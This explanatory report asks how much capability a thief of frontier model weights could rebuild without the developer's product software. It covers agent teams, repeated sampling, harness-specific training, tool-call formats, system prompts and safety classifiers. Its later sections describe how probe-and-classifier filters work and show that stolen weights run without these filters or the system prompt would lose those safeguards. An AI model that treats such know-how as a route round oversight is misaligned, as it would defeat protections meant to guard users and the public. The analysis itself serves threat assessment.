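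Coordination used up the budget of 4,800 tokens. The number of turns grew with the number of agents to the power of 1.724, so doubling the team multiplied the turns by about 3.3. In hybrid teams, where helpers report to a lead and also message each other, an attempt took 44.3 turns, 6.2 times as many as a single agent took. That left about 108 tokens of reasoning per turn, compared with about 670 for the single agent. The study also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. If that holds for newer models, a thief with very strong weights has less to gain from a team. But the study's fitted formula explained only about 37% of the variation in configurations that weren't used to fit it, so it can't reliably predict the result for a particular job.

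Results from 2026 were similarly mixed. Moonshot AI reported in January that its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% on BrowseComp alone and 78.4% as the leader of a "swarm" of helpers. However, a single agent reached 74.9% when the harness cleared old material from its context, so the swarm scored only 3.5 points higher than one agent with context management.

In February, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The project cost almost $20,000 and produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines that could compile the Linux kernel. The copies had no leader, and each claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder. This worked well while there were many separate tests to pass, but the kernel was one large task, and all 16 copies hit the same bug and overwrote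 each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by having an existing compiler, GCC, compile most of the kernel's files, so that each copy could look for faults in different files.

Adding agents still doesn't reliably improve results. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (November 2026) reviewed earlier work in which gains levelled off or fell as teams grew, and listed the reasons as duplicated output, too little variety among agents and coordination overhead.

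Every agent in Carlini's experiment ran the same weights, so a thief could run a team of agents without a second model, either by loading the stolen file on many machines or by running many conversations on one. Cheaper helpers would save money, and open-weight models could do that job. Coordinating software is also available. Barbaste and colleagues examined Omnigent, a Databricks program that directs harnesses from eleven different companies and projects. They also found that the open-source OpenHands can run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI as interchangeable parts.

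### Many attempts and one answer

Repeated sampling means giving a model the same problem several times. Its answers differ because the software picks each token partly at random. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt is right. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 10, this is 1 − 0.8^10 = 1 − 0.107, or about 89%, so a model that is right one time in five will usually produce at least one right answer in ten attempts.

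The user, however, wants one answer. If the product picks one of the ten at random, it is right 20% of the time, exactly as if it had made a single attempt. To do better it needs a checker. Suppose the checker accepts a right answer with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *b*, and the product submits the first answer that passes. Each attempt passes with probability *r* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, and an answer that has passed is right with probability *pa*/*r*. Therefore

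chance of submitting a right answer = (*pa*/*r*) × (1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*)

For *p* = 0.2, this gives:

| Checker | 10 attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 20% | 20% |
| Accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones | 66% | 69% |
| Accepts 90% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones | 84% | 96% |
| Perfect | 89% | 100% |

Even a checker that rejects only 10% of right answers and accepts only 10% of wrong ones can't raise accuracy above 69% here, however many attempts the product makes. Wrong answers are four times as common as right ones, so accepting even a small share of them lowers accuracy considerably.

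The formula also gives too high a figure for real models, because *p* varies from task to task. Suppose a model solves half of the tasks 40% of the time and the other half never. Its average is still 20%, but after ten attempts it will have solved only 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^10), or about 50%, of the tasks at least once. Brown and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2024 when they ran an open-weight DeepSeek model on a subset of SWE-bench. It solved 15.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 56% in at least one of 250. If the model had had a 15.9% chance on every task, it would have solved practically all of them in 250 attempts.

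When no program can check an answer, a product can use voting, which picks the most common answer from many attempts. This helps if the wrong answers are scattered. But if the model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more attempts make voting more likely to pick that wrong answer. Brown and colleagues found that, on mathematics problems, voting stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, although the share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept rising.

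Developers have used both methods for years. Zaharia and colleagues describe how Google's AlphaCode 2 generated up to a million programs for a contest problem, then filtered and scored them. On the exam benchmark MMLU, Google had Gemini write 32 answers to each question and took the most common one if enough of them agreed. Gemini scored 90.04% this way, compared with 83.7% when it answered once after seeing five examples. Google now offers subscribers to its two most expensive plans a setting called Deep Think, which it describes as "maximum parallel reasoning".

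A thief has the generator in all of these systems, and in programming often has the checker too, since a project's tests will run on any computer. But the thief may lack a model that the developer trained to judge answers in fields without such tests.

### Proof and discovery pipelines that outsiders rebuilt

Selecting among mathematical proofs written in ordinary language is hard, because no program can easily tell whether they are right. In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Deep Think had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. That month, two researchers outside the company, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, reported solving five of the six with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that anyone could pay to use.

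Their pipeline gives one model several jobs:

1. The model writes a proof and then tries to improve it.
2. With different instructions, the model goes through the proof line by line and lists errors and gaps.
3. The model corrects the proof using that list, and the check starts again.
4. The pipeline accepts a proof that passes the check five times in a row, and drops one that still has serious errors after ten rounds.

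Requiring a proof to pass five checks makes a weak checker much stricter. If the model wrongly passes a flawed proof 30% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the flawed proof has a 0.24% chance (0.3^5) of passing all five. But the same model is likely to overlook the same error repeatedly, so the real figure must be higher.

Huang and Yang later solved the same five problems with Grok 4 and GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro had earned 31.6% of the marks on these problems when it wrote 32 proofs and picked the best, so their pipeline's gain came largely from repairing proofs. The researchers judged their own results, and an early version gave the model short hints on two problems, though they later dropped the hints. Still, their work suggests that a thief could have got most of the benefit of Google's pipeline on problems like these without that pipeline.

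AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better programs. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the system builds further versions from the best ones. One test problem was to fit 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve reached a sum of 2.635, slightly above the previous record of 2.634.

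Google published a description of AlphaEvolve but not its code. Within weeks, the programmer Asankhaya Sharma released an open version, OpenEvolve, which reached 2.634 on the same problem. In September 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI released ShinkaEvolve, which slightly beat AlphaEvolve's packing after trying only about 150 programs. ThetaEvolve, another open system, also slightly beat it, using a single open-weight model of 8 billion parameters that it kept training during the search. Circle packing is easy to test, and these teams knew what score to aim for, so these results don't prove that the copies could match AlphaEvolve on harder problems. But the central part of such a system is the automatic test, which whoever poses the problem has to write anyway.

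### What such additions are worth in training compute

A gain of five points on one benchmark is hard to compare with ten points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to improve its score as much as the addition does. Write *B*(*C*) for the score of a model trained with compute *C*, and *B*⁺(*C*) for its score with the addition. The compute-equivalent gain is the number *g* for which

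*B*(*gC*) = *B*⁺(*C*)

If ten times more compute raises the score by *s* points and an addition raises it by *d* points, the addition's gain is *g* = 10^(*d*/*s*). When *s* is 10, an addition that raises the score by 7 points has a gain of about 5, and one that raises it by 13 points has a gain of about 20.

Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results for tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, choosing among solutions and generating training data. Most of these additions raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and a few raised them more than a twentyfold increase would. Some of the additions involve fine-tuning, which is further training that usually cost less than 1% as much as the original run. A thief of finished weights already has any fine-tuning the developer did, but has to rebuild the other additions.

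The figures date from 2023 and are not based on new experiments. Later measurements mostly use other units. In 2024, the testing organisation METR found that OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 had raised agents' success on METR's tasks by 26 percentage points. METR's work on prompts and tools added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. That year, Snell and colleagues found that using extra computation to answer could let a small model beat one 14 times larger, but only on problems the small model could already sometimes solve. On the hardest problems, using the computation for a larger model worked better.

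One number per addition would be misleading today. At the invented slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in training compute, the average difference of 0.2 points that Liu and Han found between Claude Code and a plain loop would be equivalent to about 5% more compute. The 25 points that GPT-5.6 Sol gained on ARC-AGI-3 from retained reasoning and compaction would be equivalent to more than 300 times the compute. The true slopes of these two tests surely differ, but an old average like "fivefold" is clearly a poor guide to a particular product and task. The unit doesn't work for questions about events after a model's training, because extra compute can't replace search. Gains also overlap, so multiplying the figures for several additions would overstate their combined effect.

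### If the stolen file is the small model

Everything so far favours a thief who took the largest model, because that model can also do the small model's work. This costs more, but open-weight models can bring the price down. A small model can't do the largest model's work. A thief who took GPT-5.6 Luna would have the model that free ChatGPT users get, including when they press the button for harder questions, but would lack Sol and Astra. Only another frontier model could replace those, and no developer openly releases the weights of the best ones.

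Repeated sampling can make up part of the difference. Suppose the large model solves a task 80% of the time and the small one 20%. With a perfect checker, the small model needs eight attempts to match the large one, because eight is the smallest *k* for which 1 − 0.8^*k* is at least 0.8. If each attempt costs a tenth as much, the small model is still slightly cheaper. With the checker that makes errors 10% of the time either way, the small model can't exceed 69%, however many attempts it makes. Repeated sampling also doesn't help on a task that the small model can't do.

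A small model is also a poor choice to lead a team of models, since the leader decides how to divide the job and which of the helpers' results to accept. The thief could use an open-weight model as the leader and the stolen one as a helper, but an open-weight model good enough to lead could probably do the helpers' work too, and it was available before the theft. If the open-weight model scores 60 on some set of tasks and the stolen small model scores 55, the recovered gain is negative, and the thief may have gained only a model that is cheaper to run.

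## How training fits a model to its own product software

A stolen model, even the largest, could work less well outside its own product. Developers do part of a model's post-training inside a harness, often the one they ship, and the weights adapt to that harness's tools and formats. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions reports that developers fit Claude and Qwen models to particular harnesses. Developers of closed models publish few details, so most measurements of the effect come from open-weight models.

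### Training inside a harness

This part of post-training uses reinforcement learning, which improves a model by trial and error. For a coding agent it works roughly as follows:

1. The harness gives the model a task that has an automatic test, such as a bug report, and lets it make several attempts.
2. The training software records every token the model writes.
3. The test scores each attempt.
4. The training software adjusts the weights so that the tokens in the better attempts become more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

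An attempt can succeed only if the harness can parse the model's tool calls, so the last step rewards the right tool names and edit formats along with good programming. Edit formats differ between products. Codex has the model write an edit as a patch that marks added and removed lines, while Claude Code's editing tool takes the exact old text and its replacement. If the harness compacts the history into summaries during training, the model also learns to work from them, as OpenAI's models do.

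The training software doesn't need to change the harness. *LEGO-RL* (2026) places a program between the two that records the model's exact output, even when the harness later rewrites the history. Training this way raised the score of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on SWE-bench Verified from 64.0% to 70.4% in OpenHands, from 62.4% to 68.2% in Claude Code and from 57.2% to 66.6% in OpenCode.

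How much such training helps depends on how familiar the harness already is. *Polar* (Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters in four harnesses, including these three:

| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |

Before training, the model could hardly work in Codex because it had not learned Codex's way of taking actions and submitting patches. In Qwen Code, which Alibaba built for its Qwen models, training barely improved its performance. Training shrank the gap between the two harnesses from 30.8 points to 8.8, so most of the original gap came from the model's unfamiliarity with Codex.

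*Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) describes the same effect with a simple equation:

score = ceiling − mismatch

The ceiling is the best score any model could reach through a given harness, and the mismatch is what a particular model loses by using that harness imperfectly. In one experiment with small web-page tasks, a new harness let the model make several clicks at once. The ceiling rose slightly, but the mismatch rose about ten times as much, so the score fell. After further training in the new harness, the model did better than one that had kept training in the old one. If stolen weights score poorly in a new harness, further training may therefore fix the problem, though training a frontier model takes much more hardware than running it.

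Fitting a small model to a harness can damage what it does elsewhere. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) asked Qwen models to write missing pieces of a program, before and after tuning for SWE-agent:

| Model | In SWE-agent | Without a harness |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, untuned | 0.0 | 52.9 |
| 7 billion parameters, tuned | 24.5 | 5.9 |
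| 32 billion parameters, untuned | 8.6 | 64.1 |
| 32 billion parameters, tuned | 39.6 | 66.6 |

The smaller model lost most of its ability to answer directly, but the larger one lost none of it. *JoMoHa* (2026) trained a model alongside a harness that was also learning. Without the harness, an early version of the model completed 82.5% of simulated household tasks, and a later version completed only 48.0%.

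### One tool-call format and three ways to break it

To search for an electricity tariff, Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K2 writes a marker that opens a list of tool calls, a marker that opens one call, and then an identifier such as `functions.search:0`. It then writes another marker and the tool's input, for example `{"query": "new electricity tariff"}`. The software that runs the model finds the tool's name between the dot and the colon in the identifier.

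vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run Kimi K2 in vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. On a test of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls and no malformed ones. vLLM, with the published weights, got only 218. The engineer traced the failures to three faults in the surrounding software:

- vLLM dropped a setting, so the prompt ended without the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model often continued the text instead of starting a reply.
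- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the list's programming notation ended up in the prompt.
- If the conversation contained an identifier from another system, such as `search:0`, the model sometimes imitated it and wrote `search:2`. vLLM looked for a dot, found none and threw the call away.

After repairs, about 1,000 calls were valid, but roughly a quarter of all calls still failed the checks. Some of the failed calls named a tool the request had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the tokens the model can write. vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

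### Outside hosts with the same weights

Many companies host Kimi models for their own customers, and these hosts' results show what can happen when outsiders have the weights but not the developer's serving software. Moonshot, the developer, built a test that sends the same requests to a host and to Moonshot's own service, then compares the tool calls (EvalScope, *K2-Vendor-Verifier*). In older results for Kimi K2, the similarity to Moonshot's service ranged from 92.87% at NovitaAI to 48.93% at AtlasCloud (SourcePulse, *K2-Vendor-Verifier by MoonshotAI*).

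Moonshot AI released a broader set of tests with Kimi K2.6 in 2026. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that differences between outside hosts and its own service are widespread. Many of the low scores reported for an earlier model came from wrong settings for how randomly the software picks each token. The tests also check for faults in image processing and for damage from quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. A host that quantizes a model no longer runs quite the same weights, so not every difference comes from the software.

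A thief might start from a worse position than these hosts. Moonshot publishes the template that arranges a conversation for Kimi K2 as a separate file with the weights, but a thief who copied only the weights of a closed model would not have the equivalent file. The thief also couldn't ask the developer for help, as the vLLM engineer did.

But much of the information is public. Anyone can read Codex's tool definitions and edit format in its source code, and OpenAI published the conversation template for its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025. Its closed models may use a similar one. A thief could probably recover much of a template from the model itself by trying different prompts and checking which markers the model gives a high probability. With a paid account, the thief could then use Moonshot's method to compare the stolen copy's answers with the developer's. Moonshot's full set of tests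 took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

### Losses in an unfamiliar harness

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, measured how well fine-tuned coding models work outside the harness they were trained in. They tested four open models on SWE-bench Verified, along with the two Qwen models that other teams had fine-tuned to make them. SWE-Lego and Nebius were trained on runs in OpenHands, and the other two were trained on data from elsewhere.

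| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (original) | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (original) | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

Nebius scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. SWE-Lego's score fell 44 points in OpenCode, because OpenCode could not parse its tool calls and most attempts contained no usable action. A translation program could fix this, since the model was still writing tool calls.

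Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the losses to fine-tuning, because the original models' scores varied by fewer points from harness to harness. But those scores were also lower to begin with. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3-32B kept only 28% of its OpenHands score, while the three models fine-tuned from it kept between 31% and 71%. Only Nebius kept a smaller share than its original, 41% against 56%. Part of the loss therefore probably occurs because models of this size work poorly with a bare command line. Fine-tuning also helped outside the training harness. The fine-tuned models beat their originals in 15 of the 16 comparisons.

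The researchers suspect that a model learns planning habits, such as when to stop exploring and start editing, from the harness it is trained in. When they asked two of the models to write a plan before starting, scores in Claude Code and OpenCode rose by only about 2 points. But when they fine-tuned a model on just 576 successful runs that included plans, all from Claude Code, it also improved in harnesses it hadn't been trained in.

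Developers have a commercial reason to reduce this dependence, because many customers run the models in their own harnesses. According to *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained in many harnesses was better than one trained in a single harness at skills such as tracking the state of a task and recovering from errors. *Harness Annealing* (2026) trains models to score well with as little outside support as possible. Varied training doesn't always prevent the dependence, though. Nex-N1 had learned from runs in many formats, and its score still fell to 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent. Where such training works, it makes stolen weights more useful, because they depend less on the harness the thief lacks.

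### Frontier models outside their native harness

*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 67 office tasks that mix several languages, reports the largest recent drop in a frontier model's score outside its own product software. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 out of 1 in Claude Code, 0.805 in Hermes, 0.778 in OpenClaw and 0.698 in Codex. A thief limited to Codex would get 76% of the Claude Code score, and one who used Hermes would get 87%.

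Each figure is the best of three runs for that combination. When the researchers instead took the best of three attempts at each task, Opus 4.8 rose to 0.786 in Codex but hardly changed in Claude Code, so some of the gap comes from inconsistent work that a retry could fix. Claude may also have been poorly connected to Codex, but other companies' models did well there. GLM-5.2 had its best score in Codex, and GLM-5.1 varied by only 0.009 across all four harnesses. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored lower in Codex (0.808) than in Hermes (0.837).

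*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on three sets of command-line and professional tasks. It compared each model's native harness with OpenHands, Pi, DeepSeek's harness and a coding agent built from the openJiuwen framework. The "other harnesses" column gives the lowest and highest scores among those four, and the last column divides the highest by the native score.

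| Model and native harness | Benchmark | Native | Other harnesses | Best other / native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | TUA-Bench | 68.9 | 58.2–65.4 | 95% |
| | ALE-CLI | 54.3 | 43.5–53.1 | 98% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4 | 49.2 | 30.2–57.1 | 116% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | TUA-Bench | 63.7 | 61.0–66.4 | 104% |
| | ALE-CLI | 56.3 | 49.0–58.5 | 104% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4 | 55.6 | 49.2–60.3 | 109% |

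A thief who tried all four harnesses would match or nearly match the native harness's score every time. The last column is somewhat too favourable, because the best of four single runs is partly due to luck. But a bad choice of harness would lower the score considerably. Opus 5 solved 19 of the 63 Terminal-Bench tasks in Pi, compared with 31 in Claude Code and 36 in OpenHands.

On each of these benchmarks, Astra did better in at least one other harness than in Codex, so close fitting to Codex is probably not the whole reason OpenAI models lost the most in Ramp's command-line harness.

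Many of the failures came from small mismatches between a model's habits and a harness's rules. Pi sets no time limit on commands, and 34 runs got stuck in a command that never finished. Astra, which did well in Pi, set its own limits on most commands. Kimi K3 often sent OpenHands an edit without the new text, and 48 of its runs ended because OpenHands stops a run after several identical failures. On one task, OpenHands stopped Kimi after it had finished its design but before it had written any code. The same design passed in Pi and openJiuwen.

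A thief can fix faults like these by adding a time limit or returning a clearer error message, the kind of adjustment that *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) recommends. The paper finds that some features, such as showing exactly what an edit changed, help every model family, but no single set of tools suits them all.

### Abilities that move from software into the weights

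McAteer (2026) argues in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* that models keep learning, through training, to do things their harnesses used to handle. For example, in October 2022, a method called ReAct used a prompt to make a model alternate between reasoning and acting. Current models do this without such a prompt.

McAteer's account of AutoGPT, a 2023 program that let a model work alone in a loop, shows why an external loop was not enough. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 99.5% per step, it completes the task about 90% of the time. The same loop becomes useful because the model has improved, and that improvement is in the weights.

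However, training can't move all of a harness's benefits into the model's weights. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) changed a coding harness while training the model in it. The gains from written guidance remained after the researchers removed the guidance, but the model still needed the new tools and automatic checks to reach its full score. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), whether a model could keep a harness's benefit without the harness depended on the model's size.

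If models already do much of what harnesses once did for them, further work on a harness should add little. In Liu and Han's test, a year-old release of Claude Code solved about as many hard tasks as a current one, which fits that prediction. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested the prediction more extensively by running 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice per release. The average score was 30.5%, with no significant trend across releases. One of the earliest releases had the best score, 39.0%. Average token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones.

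Individual releases scored between 23% and 39%. Repeating a run changed the outcome of about 12% of tasks, which by itself would spread the scores of 35 identical releases over roughly 10 points. The actual range was wider, so the releases probably did differ, but they did not consistently improve. The ten-minute limit on each attempt may have put the later releases at some disadvantage, because they used more steps. Alibaba may also have designed them for newer Qwen models than the one tested.

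### What a same-sized model could not learn

In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) asked when training can replace a harness. They put a small model in a harness that called it many times, and recorded the calls. They then trained a student model of the same size on the records and tested it without the harness.

One task was to write strings of 64 brackets of four kinds, with every opening bracket matched by a closing one in the right order. The other was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, played on a five-by-five grid. Each task had a familiar version, similar to the training data, and an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar version had different bracket frequencies in the first task and longer solutions in Sokoban.

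One harness could take back the model's steps. A checker estimated the chance *V* that the model would still finish correctly, and the harness undid a step with a probability of about

1 − *V*(after the step) / *V*(before the step)

If a step lowered the chance from 80% to 20%, the harness undid it 75% of the time. Another harness, for Sokoban only, kept a list of possible positions and explored the most promising first, trying the two moves the model rated most likely. It solved 99% of familiar puzzles and 98% of unfamiliar ones.

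The students that started from the original model ended close to its score, well below the harness's score, and those that started from scratch did even worse. Using twenty times as many records made little difference.

Larger students did better, and on Sokoban the largest overtook the harness that undid steps. No student matched the harness that kept a list of positions, but the gap fell from 65 points to 13 as the students grew more than fiftyfold. A simpler harness, which deleted the last four brackets after an error, was easier to learn. A same-sized student scored 97.0% on familiar strings, compared with 99.6% for the harness. On unfamiliar strings, the student scored only 67.7% and the harness 87.3%. Writing out more reasoning also helped. On 20-step arithmetic problems, a model without a harness matched the harness once its training covered at least 19 of the steps.

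The paper's main theorem explains why size and reasoning length matter. It concerns a problem like finding whether any route leads from one place to another on a map of one-way streets. The model in the harness only has to determine whether a street runs directly between two places. The harness keeps a list of the places it has reached and queries the model about the streets leading out of them. For a map of *N* places, it needs at most *N*² queries and memory proportional to *N*.

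The student must answer from the whole map by itself. The theorem is that no student with a fixed number of layers and only a short chain of reasoning can answer correctly for every map. A fixed number of layers can perform only a fixed number of steps in sequence, but a route can be arbitrarily long. Formally, the proof assumes that NL, a class of problems that includes this one, is not contained in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

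"Short" means that the length of the reasoning grows only with the logarithm of the map's size. A map of 1,000 places has a million possible streets, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so the student could write some fixed multiple of 20 tokens. Current reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so the theorem doesn't limit them directly. The theorem also doesn't rule out a student that is right about most maps.

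Gai and colleagues found a similar gap in competition mathematics, using Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode switched off. The model solved about 31% of problems alone and 43.6% in a harness that made 85 calls to write and combine solutions. A student model of the same size solved about 36%, capturing roughly 40% of the harness's gain. A student that started from a 4-billion-parameter model closed the gap.

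If a developer has trained a large model on results that a smaller model achieved with a harness, a thief who steals the large model gets much of the harness's benefit. When a harness helps by calling the model many times and using an external memory, the benefit can stay outside the weights. But even a harness that a model cannot replace may be easy to write. For example, the route search in the theorem is a standard exercise for programming students.

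### Why harnesses keep growing

Production harnesses have become more elaborate while models have improved, which is one objection to absorption. Between March 2025 and February 2026, Codex averaged 12.4 releases a week and OpenCode 18, according to Ben Sghaier and colleagues. But developers may drop a function once the model can do it, then build support for harder work that the model can't yet do alone. A more capable model can also use tools that an older one couldn't have used reliably.

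The history of Qwen Code only partly supports this objection. Releases with a larger share of new features tended to score higher, although the overall trend was flat. But one of the largest changes added 4,740 lines so the program could work in several languages, and another added 14,550 lines for a new input and output format. Bug fixes made up about 30% of the changes across the five harnesses in the study. Such work can make a product more useful without helping the model solve a task.

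## System prompts and safety filters

Developers add a system prompt to steer the model with text, and they add safety classifiers and account checks to limit what users can get from it. These parts of the product are not meant to make the model more capable, and for some purposes a thief of the weights would be better off without them.

### What a published system prompt contains

Anthropic publishes the core system prompts for its chat apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, they give Claude current information, such as the date, and encourage habits such as putting code in Markdown, a simple formatting language. Changes to these prompts don't affect the API, where customers supply their own instructions. A thief could write a new system prompt, as many paying customers already do.

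The prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) starts with facts about the model and the company's products. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares it with the prompt for Fable 5 and finds that most of the notable changes concern refusals and tone. Claude must now decline requests for song lyrics, poems and passages from books, except lyrics and poems from before 1929. It must not draw well-known characters, even with code. It may describe signs of an overdose of illegal drugs but may not give doses. Anthropic also asks for short answers and bans the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward".

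The app inserts the current date and time near the end of the prompt, next to the model's knowledge cutoff. Willison points out that this position suits prompt caching because the text before it stays the same.

A prompt can also give a model news from after its training. Willison (2026) quotes a passage from Claude Opus 5's prompt about Anthropic suspending access to two models on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls and restoring it on 1 July. In the same prompt, Anthropic instructs Claude to send questions about prices and message limits to a support page, an instruction that would be useless to a thief.

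Most instructions for using tools seem to be in separate blocks of text that Anthropic doesn't publish. When Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from the published prompt, its reply listed extra blocks for memory, web search, citations and file creation, which the app adds when those features are on. A model's account of its own prompt can be wrong. But *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) links to a public collection of leaked prompts that includes one for Fable 5.1, so a thief may be able to find such text without stealing it.

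### How much a system prompt adds to task scores

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, measured what individual parts of a harness contribute. They had AI agents improve a minimal harness over ten rounds, using GPT-5.4 on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. They then put the improved parts into the original harness one at a time.

| Harness | Score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
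| Original | 69.7% | |
| With the new memory only | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| With the new tools only | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| With the new middleware only | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| With the new system prompt only | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| With all four | 77.0% | +7.3 |

Middleware is code that runs between the model's steps. Here it made the model check its work once more before finishing. Memory, tools and middleware each raised the score, but the system prompt did not.

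It's less clear that the new prompt did any harm. If each score averages two runs, and reruns change 13% of outcomes as they did for Liu and Han, two identical harnesses would typically differ by about two points. The losses from the prompt and the gains from the middleware are both about that size, and only the gain from memory is clearly larger.

The original harness also had a system prompt, so the experiment did not test a model without one. The new prompt contained 79 lines of general rules for careful work. The new memory was also written advice, but its 12 lessons covered specific problems, such as how to package source code. Specific advice seems to have helped where general advice did not. However, the lessons came from attempts at the same 89 tasks that Lin and colleagues used for scoring, so the results probably overstate the memory's benefit. On SWE-bench Verified, which was not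 used to develop the improvements, the complete new harness scored 75.6% and the original 75.2%.

Lin and colleagues also tested ACE, an earlier method that improves only a written playbook for the model. ACE scored 68.9% on Terminal-Bench 2, slightly below the original harness. It scored 74.6% on SWE-bench Verified, where it used 29% more tokens than the original, partly because every call includes the playbook.

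Harness developers have also been relying less on prompt text. Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eight harnesses in April and July 2026 and found that developers were moving rules about behaviour from prompts into configuration settings.

A system prompt can matter more for how a model treats people. In tests before its June 2026 release, Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. Anthropic largely corrected this by changing the claude.ai system prompt while it worked on a fix in training. A thief who ran those weights without a system prompt would get the uncorrected behaviour, though they could paste in the published prompt.

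### From two filters to a probe and a classifier

A safety classifier can enforce a rule even when the main model would break it. In January 2025, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* described a system with one classifier that read the user's request and a second that read the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway through. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content.

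In automated tests, 86% of 10,000 attempts to get forbidden answers succeeded without the classifiers, and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers required 23.7% more computation and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points.

The 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced both costs. It uses a probe, a very small classifier that works on the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. In its simplest form, a probe multiplies a list of activations *h* by a list of trained weights *w* and adds a constant:

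score = *w* · *h* + *b*

The model has to compute *h* anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Only conversations with a high score go to a larger classifier, which examines the request and the answer together. If the larger classifier uses an amount of compute *c* per conversation and the probe passes on a fraction *f* of them, the average extra compute per conversation is about *fc*. For example, a classifier that uses 20% as much compute as the main model adds only 1% if it examines one conversation in twenty. Anthropic reported about 1% extra compute for its own system, and a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic.

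Anthropic uses this two-stage design against cyber misuse of Fable 5.1. It trained the classifiers on examples of harmful conversations and on attacks its automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks, which it considers the main route to widespread abuse. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the checks in Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, memories, search results and data from connected tools. A document the model has opened can therefore trigger a filter even when the user's question is harmless.

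### Why filters block harmless requests

Harmful requests are so rare that most of the requests blocked by even an accurate filter are harmless. Suppose 10 requests in a million are harmful, and a filter blocks 9 of them along with 0.05% of the harmless requests, or about 500. Fewer than 2% of the blocked requests are then harmful. Blocking the tenth harmful request usually requires a stricter filter, which blocks even more harmless ones.

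Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company calls this a "safety margin", and it made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. When Anthropic loosened the biology filter in August, it kept restrictions on virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

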